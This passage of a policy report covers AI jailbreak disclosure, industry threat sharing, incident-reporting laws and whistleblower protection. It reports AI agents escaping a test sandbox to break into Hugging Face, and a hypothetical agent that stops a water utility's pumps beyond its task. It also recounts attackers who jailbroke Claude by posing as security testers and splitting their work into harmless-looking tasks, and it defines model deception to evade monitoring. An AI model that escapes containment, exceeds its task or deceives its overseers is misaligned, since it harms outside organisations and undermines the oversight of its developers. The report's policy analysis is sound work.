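- It will work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic acknowledges that some of these commitments continue earlier work. All of them are voluntary, although Anthropic made them while preparing to sell shares to the public, just after the government had shown that it could take the company's best products off the market. The second commitment addresses the June problem most directly. If it had been in force, officials might have heard about the jailbreak from Anthropic first, along with the company's assessment and a plan for a fix.

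### Scoring a jailbreak

The announcement also proposed a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, which Anthropic was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic published a fuller draft once Fable was back. It defines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below.

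Suppose a security researcher spends four months finding a way to make a model write working attacks on hospital record systems. She tells only the developer. The four criteria would apply roughly as follows:

| Criterion | What it measures | The invented jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | High: no public tool or model can write these attacks, and an expert would need weeks |
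| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | Low: it works on several hospital systems, but for only one type of flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | High: it works on the first try, for someone with no special skill in using AI |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Zero: finding it took months of specialist work, and the researcher has kept it confidential |

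Reviewers add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. In this case they might raise it if the developer had no quick way to block the technique.

The same jailbreak's score can change over time. If someone posted the researcher's method online, discoverability would rise to its maximum. If another company released a model that wrote the same attacks for anyone who asked, capability gain would fall to zero, and under the draft's rules scoring would stop at CJS-0. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it then would have been serious, but one that reveals it today adds nothing because every security scanner already detects it.

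Amazon's finding would probably score CJS-0 under this rule, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. Anthropic had just lost its main product over that finding, so it had an obvious reason to prefer such a rule. The rule is still sensible, since blocking help that attackers can easily get elsewhere protects few people. Its weakness is that one developer's poor safeguards can make jailbreaks of everyone else's models count as less serious. Safeguards do vary widely. The research group FAR.AI tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and broke the safeguards of two for under $300 each, while those of Fable 5 and one rival model withstood the tests.

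CNAS proposed different criteria on June 26, before the government lifted the controls on Fable. CNAS would also consider whether a jailbreak still works throughout a long conversation or a long autonomous task, which matters when a model carries out an attack over many steps. The larger difference is who does the scoring. Anthropic plans to use its scale to guide its own response, while CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on other companies' models and then judge the risk. A government assessment would carry more weight with officials than a score from the company whose product is at stake, but CAISI would need more staff to provide it quickly.

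*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks covering capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The article compares the scale to CVSS, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. All four companies named in the June announcement belong to the Forum. By early December the scale was still a proposal, and there was no public sign that any government had agreed to act on its scores.

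### The missing procedure

Amazon began by telling Anthropic privately, which is the first step in coordinated disclosure. That practice offers little guidance on when to tell a government. Fable had been on sale for only two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent, but waiting would have been risky if the flaw had been as dangerous as officials feared.

The report then reached the cabinet through a chief executive's conversation about something else. This route was fast, but the Treasury and Commerce secretaries heard about the matter before there was any public sign that CAISI, which already had a testing agreement with Anthropic, had tested whether weaker models could do the same. Those tests would have addressed the main point in dispute.

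Acting before the evidence was complete may still have been reasonable. Anthropic had said that the abilities behind the safeguards were dangerous, and a major partner had reported a way past the safeguards. A short pause would have done little harm if officials had set a review date and stated what the company had to do to end the pause. Instead they used an export rule that Anthropic could obey only by shutting out every customer. CNAS suggests a range of responses, from fixing the jailbreak, to limiting access to users with verified identities, to closing public access in the most serious cases.

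Anthropic's June 12 statement supported giving the government the power to stop a release, but under a law with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Anthropic has since set up a team that watches its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock and a public programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* welcomes the programme's openness, but notes that it covers only hacking and that most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The White House framework finished in August deals with models before release, and nothing public shows what officials would do about a jailbreak found after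 release.

In June, officials applied a threshold of sorts. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. Anthropic's April warning had helped set that bar. A developer that finds a similar leap in capability in its next model now has a commercial reason to describe it more modestly.

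## Threat information shared among companies and with governments

Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw in Fable 5 before it told the White House. By then, both companies had been part of an agreement among six rival developers for more than a year to warn one another about jailbreaks, attackers and dangerous abilities. Companies also publish reports on misuse they have caught, and some pass information to governments privately. Almost all of this sharing is voluntary, and outsiders can't see most of what is exchanged privately.

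### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed the agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* limits it to risks to national security and public safety, and to three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards. Examples are a new jailbreak and data poisoning, in which someone plants material in the training data to change how a model behaves.
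- Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including who the attackers are and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons, skill in hacking or a capacity to act without human direction.

These categories leave out a lot. For example, a warning about a fraudster who writes scam emails with an ordinary paid account may not qualify, because the fraudster has not broken into anything.

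The Frontier Model Forum has published conditions for sharing an item, but it has not explained step by step how a member submits one. The item must fit one of the three categories. Members share it through legal and technical systems that the Forum built to keep it confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. The Forum lists nine purposes for which the recipient may use it, including improving safeguards, designing tests and planning for incidents. If Anthropic sent OpenAI a new jailbreak, OpenAI could try it on its own models and train a classifier to stop it, but could not use it to build a more attractive product.

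The clearest public example of a warning passing between members predates the agreement. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse, the Forum alerted researchers at the other companies. The Forum has not said who now checks shared information, how fast it reaches the other companies or whether recipients must act on it. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (November 2025), part of the non-profit's assessment of AI companies, described the details of the agreement's implementation and use as unclear.

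The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test sets for "dual-use" prompts, questions that a legitimate scientist and an attacker might both ask. The update gives no count of the items shared and no example of an attack that a warning prevented, so outsiders cannot tell how active the exchange is.

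The Frontier Model Forum's sharing of threat information did not include governments. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring what to share with them, and its next step was to bring in other frontier developers.

### Threat reports that companies publish

Public threat reports reach people outside the Forum's agreement, and they cover scams and propaganda as well as hacking. The Future of Life Institute lists a series from OpenAI that began in 2024 and includes a report on a covert Iranian influence operation. Google and Microsoft also sell security services, so they can combine what they see in their own AI products with what they learn from investigating attacks on customers. In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence group described malware that queried a language model while running in order to rewrite its own code.

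A case that Anthropic disclosed the same month shows the usual stages. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool, and spent about ten days investigating the extent of the operation. During that time it banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. On November 13 it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

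The attackers had told Claude that they worked for a security firm running defensive tests, and had split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are the network addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have targeted them. Some also doubted that Claude had worked as independently as the report claimed. The report partly addresses both complaints. Anthropic explained that the group relied mostly on common open-source tools, which leave fewer distinctive traces than custom malware, and acknowledged that Claude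 sometimes overstated its findings or made up login details that did not work. But network addresses would still have been useful to a company trying to find out whether it was one of the 30, and without them nobody outside Anthropic could test its account.

Publication came about two months after detection, too late to warn the organisations under attack. The private notice in September was their early warning.

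### The AI sharing centre that the White House ordered

Other industries share threat information through permanent organisations called information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). In the United States, the banking, hospital and technology industries each have one. If a bank discovers a wave of fraudulent emails, it can send the attackers' web addresses to the banking centre. Analysts there remove the bank's name, so that competitors don't learn who was attacked, and pass the addresses to other members, who block them. Small banks can therefore benefit from the work of large ones.

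The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC) to spread information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's centre, objected in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the existing centres could do it. IT-ISAC had a stake in the outcome, but a hospital under attack by AI-assisted hackers would probably turn to the health-sector ISAC it already knows.

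More than six months later, there was still no AI-ISAC. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). CISA had already published a playbook in January 2025 for companies to voluntarily share information about AI security incidents.

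The government has since put its effort into other bodies, including the vulnerability clearinghouse that the June order created and a presidential AI task force. The task force has set up subcommittees on infrastructure operators, incident reporting and law enforcement. CISA has been absent from public discussion of the task force, and experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously* (Geller, 2026) said the group could have trouble dealing with infrastructure operators without CISA.

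On August 4, 2026, an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations led by Nvidia proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation, which announced the plan, said there was still no widely adopted framework for sharing AI failures in confidence. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) lists the draft principles, under which members would report incidents and near misses confidentially and notify affected organisations promptly. Analysts would examine the whole system around a model, including its tools and human operators, and no single vendor could control the findings.

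Such an exchange could be most useful for sharing near misses. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that an AI agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news, yet other companies running similar agents need to know about it. Ordinary software disclosure suits these cases poorly because there is often no patch to issue. The alliance announced SAFE as a draft open to comment. Later that month, OpenAI and more than 130 other organisations signed an open letter calling for a coordinated response to AI-enabled attacks.

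### The case for a fusion centre

In an ISAC, companies mostly tell one another what has happened to them. A "fusion centre" would combine company and government information, including secret intelligence. Hersman (2026) argues for a fusion centre devoted to AI threats in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. She calls the June dispute over Fable a "pickup game" in which officials and Anthropic made up the rules as they went, without a shared set of facts.

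Her argument concerns biology more than hacking. Cyberattacks are common, so companies and officials have long shared information about them. No comparable arrangement exists for biological attacks, which are rare, and much of what governments know about who wants biological weapons is highly classified. AI models are also improving. On a 2025 benchmark, one model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, although the test measured knowledge and not the ability to make a weapon.

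Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a hostile laboratory is stuck on one step in producing a virus. An AI developer that doesn't know the step matters may let its model explain it to anyone who asks. If warned by the agency, the developer could test the model on that step, block the answer and search its logs for people who had already asked. That search might lead the agency to a second laboratory.

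Several think tanks have reached similar conclusions. Hersman cites the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which wants a "federal fusion point for AI risk information", and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which wants the government to share national security intelligence with frontier developers. CNAS also recommends more sharing with the industry.

Classification makes such a centre hard to run. Only staff with security clearances could read the intelligence, which would shut out many foreign engineers and favour large companies that can afford a cleared team. A developer might have to block a whole area of questions without telling customers or outside scientists why, so they couldn't check whether the reason was good. Companies would also be giving information about their users to a government that had just forced two models offline. Hersman acknowledges that trust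 is low after June but sees this as a reason to build the centre before the next crisis. She is probably right about the timing, since the June talks began only after the order had shut the models down. But a centre that could also restrict models would have trouble getting candid information, so it would be better to keep information sharing separate from the power to restrict models.

### Why companies hold back

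Developers cite competition law more than any other obstacle to sharing threat information. It restricts agreements between rivals, and it is unclear enough about when a safety warning becomes collusion that company lawyers hesitate to let researchers call their counterparts. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that in late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can ask the agencies for an opinion, but the answer often takes months.

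One example is distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. The new model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. American companies accuse Chinese developers of using deception to do this on an industrial scale. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information through the Forum to detect distillation. But Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, later testified that members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

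Two senators and two representatives introduced a bill on July 23, 2026 that would protect companies that share information about six kinds of AI security risk, including distillation by hostile states, help with weapons and loss of human control over AI. It would also let companies agree to delay a model. They would have to show that they acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks, and they would have to notify the Justice Department before any joint delay. A *Just Security* article calls abuse highly unlikely with these safeguards, but it was written by people who drafted an earlier version of the proposal. A joint delay deserves more suspicion than sharing information about a jailbreak, because rivals that agree to hold products back may also be protecting their profits.

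The law may do less to stop companies from sharing threat information than they suggest. The Forum's members already exchange jailbreaks legally, and *Just Security* acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalry also keep leading companies from cooperating.

Existing law does little to ease companies' fear of lawsuits and penalties. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share certain technical data about cyberattacks, but it does not cover a jailbreak that yields advice on growing a virus. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026) reports that the act's protection is due to lapse on December 11, 2026. On November 12, the president's task force discussed how to let infrastructure operators report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, but it adopted no new protection.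 Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that a federal council the Department of Homeland Security revived for infrastructure companies also lacks its predecessor's liability shield.

Trade secrets matter most when companies share information about capabilities of concern, because a warning about such a capability also shows rivals how good the model is. The Forum's agreement forbids rivals from exploiting this information commercially, but their engineers will still know what is possible.

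A member can also receive warnings without sending any, and it risks little embarrassment because the Forum does not publish who contributes. Developers outside the Forum cannot contribute through it. *Just Security* notes that SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, is not a member, and neither is any start-up or smaller company.

Civil society has even less access. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists civil society among the groups the Forum should help to share information with one another, but every board member works for one of the six companies, and members must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. There are good reasons not to send a working jailbreak to hundreds of campaign groups, but they apply less to totals, such as how many warnings members exchanged and how many led to a fix. Sharing those totals would let outsiders judge whether the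 arrangement works.

### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an attempt to extend information sharing across borders. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces the text, in which policymakers, researchers and developers commit to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". They recognise the value of prompt information on serious cyber incidents, on incidents in which people lose control of an AI system and on "other material precursor signals of serious harm", which could include near misses.

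The declaration's signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so there is no office to receive an alert, no common format and no deadline. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the six countries that signed at first: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs. The declaration stayed open to others. The Dutch government's list from the next day adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI.

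The United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Amazon is on neither government's list, so only half of the Forum's six members have joined. Four civil society and research organisations endorsed the text, including LawZero, the safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. But the alerts it describes would pass among companies and governments, with no stated role for such groups.

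## Incident reports that the law requires

A company that signs the Paris Call or belongs to the Frontier Model Forum still decides what to tell others. Incident-reporting laws limit that choice. They specify who must report which events, to whom and by when, and the penalty for failing to report. As of December 2026, California and the European Union have such laws in force for frontier models, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. The two American laws apply mostly after someone has been hurt, so it is unclear whether California's covered the best-known AI accident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

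### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers rarely publish how many operations they use, so outsiders can't always tell who must comply. In January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to qualify, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026).

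These companies must report any "critical safety incident". The text of the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
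- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control.

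Deception is the only one of the four kinds of incident that SB 53 requires developers to report even if no one has been harmed. Thieves who steal a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, but the developer doesn't have to tell the state about the theft unless it leads to an injury or a catastrophe.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the California Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency. The report gives the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved a model in use inside the company. Members of the public can file reports too. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. This shorter deadline applies only to events that already meet one of the four descriptions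 in the definition, so a malfunction that might soon kill someone but fits none of them does not trigger it.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send OES a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could give earlier warning than incident reports, because they cover models not yet on sale and are due whether or not anyone has been hurt. However, the developer both carries out the assessments and writes the summaries.

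California's public records law does not give the public access to either kind of document. OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after weighing risks to trade secrets and security.

Only the attorney general can sue over a missing report. The penalty applies only to developers above the revenue threshold, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is only 0.2% of a year's revenue even for a company just over the threshold.

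### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments bring the act into line with SB 53. Both laws define a critical safety incident the same way.

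New York's deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. Under the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, reports the same rule in the enacted law. A developer therefore can't delay the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. California's period starts when a developer "discovers" an incident, which leaves more room to argue about the start date.

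Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large developers pay the office's costs. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) points out that the office can also write its own rules, whereas California relies on recommendations to its legislature to update definitions. The New York bill expressly allows the office to consider additional reporting requirements, so it may be able to require more reporting without a new law.

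If the federal government adopts an equivalent reporting rule, both states can let developers follow it instead. New York would still require a copy of each report.

### The EU AI Act and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duty began in August 2025. According to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), the AI Office could enforce it from August 2026 for new models but must wait until August 2027 for models that were already on the market.

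The Code of Practice turns "undue delay" into a number of days. Its deadlines, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
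- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

The two-day deadline also applies if a developer reasonably suspects, without proof, that its model caused the disruption, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes. After the first report, the developer must send updates until the incident is resolved, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The Code also commits developers to correcting what went wrong, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that these commitments last for a model's whole life, including the time before release.

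CSET explains that regulators will assume a company following the Code complies with the act. A company that has not signed it must show in another way that it reported promptly.

Article 73 of the act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report incidents to national authorities. The deadline is 15 days in most cases and 2 days in urgent ones, according to Freshfields.

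| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Since August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 for new models |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
| First report due | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
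| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| Usual recipient | OES | Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### One incident under the three laws

Suppose a large developer has signed the Code and sells the same model in California, New York and the EU. On Monday, February 1, 2027, it learns that an AI agent running on the model has broken into a French water company's control system and stopped the pumps for six hours. The agent's user had asked only for routine maintenance on another network. Engineers restart the pumps, nobody is hurt, and the repairs cost €2 million.

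Neither American law is likely to require a report. The damage is far below $1 billion and no one was injured, so the developer would have to report only if the agent had deceived the developer in a way that showed a higher risk of catastrophe. Under the EU Code, the developer must report the cyberattack by Saturday, February 6. If the attack had permanently wrecked the pumps, the report might be due by Wednesday, February 3.

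Now suppose a hospital patient was injured because the water stopped. The developer has lost control of a model and someone has been hurt, so both American laws apply. The New York report is due on Thursday, February 4, and the California report on Tuesday, February 16. If the agent is still inside other water systems and lives are in danger, the developer has until Tuesday, February 2, to alert the police or another suitable authority. The EU deadline for the cyberattack is still February 6.

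The agent did the same thing in both versions, but whether the American states learn of it depends on whether a patient happened to need water during those six hours.

### The intrusions that developers disclosed in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face and OpenAI. In a later technical report, OpenAI attributed much of the activity to a research model it used only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

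Earlier signs had appeared in May, when agents used a piece of OpenAI's internal software to communicate with one another in ways the company did not expect. In early July, agents compromised the same software, which led to an outage. Nobody outside the company had yet been harmed, and neither event clearly fits SB 53's definition.

By July 24, coverage such as SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* had told the public that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI had published its technical report by late August. The intrusion was one of dozens of "loss-of-control" incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

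Pho (2026) concludes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI did not have to tell California about the Hugging Face intrusion. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who leads the State Assembly's privacy committee, says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the threshold. The office's view is closer to the text of the law. Nobody was injured and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion, so three of the law's four definitions of a reportable incident do not apply. The fourth could be argued either way, because it depends on whether the agents used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI or simply broke through its controls, and on whether a hacking test counts as a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

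The EU's duty fits the event better, because the Code lists cyberattacks. But the AI Act is aimed mainly at models that developers place on the EU market, and the research model was not for sale. The intrusion also happened before the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August.

California keeps these reports confidential, so outsiders can't settle the question by looking for one. Beginning January 1, 2027, OES must send anonymised summaries to the legislature and the governor. New York's first summary is due a year later, and Article 55 does not require the AI Office to publish a count. So for 2026, the public record of AI incidents consists largely of what companies chose to disclose and what journalists and investigators found.

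### Subpoenas

Investigators can demand information that the reporting laws may not cover. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In November he sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face intrusion, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

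Congress has passed no law on AI incident reports, but the Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and testimony from companies under its general power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices.

Subpoenas have no threshold of 50 casualties, so agencies can use them to obtain internal emails and records of near misses that no reporting law covers. But they provide poor early warning, because an agency has to suspect something before it knows what to ask for, and by then the danger has usually passed or caused harm. Companies that expect subpoenas also have a reason to write less down.

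### Where to set the threshold

The intrusions have already changed the politics of SB 53. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). On November 18 he announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

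In December Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would cut the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. It would also require developers to disclose incidents in which they lose control of a model, and would let a state agency shut models down in an emergency. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, supports amending it.

The rule on loss of control would matter more than the lower casualty figure, which has drawn attention, because it would make the model's behaviour reportable whatever the damage. The lower figure alone would have made little difference in July, because nobody was hurt.

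The case against a low threshold is mostly practical. Developers deliberately have models attack practice systems, and the models try things their testers did not expect. If every surprise were reportable, OES could receive far more reports than it could read. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi (2026) says that how incident information is sorted is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Ziosi also concludes that the state must make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

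A low threshold could also discourage voluntary sharing, as the Frontier Model Forum warns. But the early signs at OpenAI show the drawback of leaving everything below the threshold to the company's judgement, because a warning in May could have helped other developers testing similar agents.

A workable rule might require developers to report when a model gains unauthorized access to a system outside their control. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion without covering every odd result inside a test environment. Developers could then include less serious events, such as those of May and early July, in the summaries that large companies already send to OES every three months. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to try something similar.

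### How aviation protects confidential reports

Aviation handles the same problem with two systems. In the United States, an aircraft operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident or certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report lesser problems in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it since 1976 on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation. NASA has no power to punish a pilot, and its staff remove identifying details before sharing a report.

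People who file reports also get legal protection. Section 91.25 of the federal aviation rules bars the FAA from using these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will generally not penalize a person who reported it to NASA within ten days, if the violation was unintentional and the person has a clean recent record. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace therefore has a good reason to report the mistake.

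SB 53 and the RAISE Act keep incident reports from the public, but prosecutors can still receive them. California can pass a developer's report to other agencies, and New York's office must consider sending it to the attorney general, who can sue the company. SB 53 protects some employees who raise concerns, but this protection doesn't cover a company that reports its own mistake.

AI regulators could not copy the aviation system unchanged. Removing a pilot's name can make a report anonymous because thousands of pilots fly similar routes, but so few companies build frontier models that a competitor could often guess which one had the accident. A company's decision to run a risky test with weak controls also differs from a pilot's unintentional slip, and broad immunity could let a company escape responsibility by reporting first. A narrower rule would suit AI better. Regulators could not use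 a near-miss report as evidence against the company that filed it, but this protection would end once the incident had injured someone or breached another organisation's systems.

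## Warnings from employees

When a company keeps a problem to itself, usually only its employees know about it. They see test results the company never publishes and know when managers have loosened a safeguard or cut testing short to meet a launch date.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by people who help AI whistleblowers, points out that OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. The public later learned of incidents involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and the websites of US government agencies. OpenAI had kept at least one incident quiet for weeks before outside investigators found it. An employee could have told a regulator sooner, but might have lost their job for doing so.

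### Why ordinary whistleblower law misses AI dangers

Whistleblower laws prohibit employers from punishing people who report wrongdoing. Most American whistleblower laws define wrongdoing as a breach of some other law, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. For example, a company may break no law by releasing a model with weak safeguards or running a risky experiment.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the Hugging Face intrusion as an example. If an OpenAI employee had realised beforehand that a model might break out of its test environment and had warned a government body, it is unclear whether any law would have protected that employee. One federal statute covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Federal protection for private-sector workers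 is generally limited to reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states, though not New York, protect only reports of illegal acts.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right-to-warn letter

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. By refusing, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. Another former OpenAI researcher, William Saunders, told a Senate hearing that September that the agreement also forbade people to reveal that they had signed it. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee had no concerns or had agreed not to mention them.

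After press coverage in May 2024, OpenAI released most former employees from agreements not to criticize the company. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower protections, which focus on illegal activity, were insufficient because many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

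In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that, of the seven AI companies it had assessed, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

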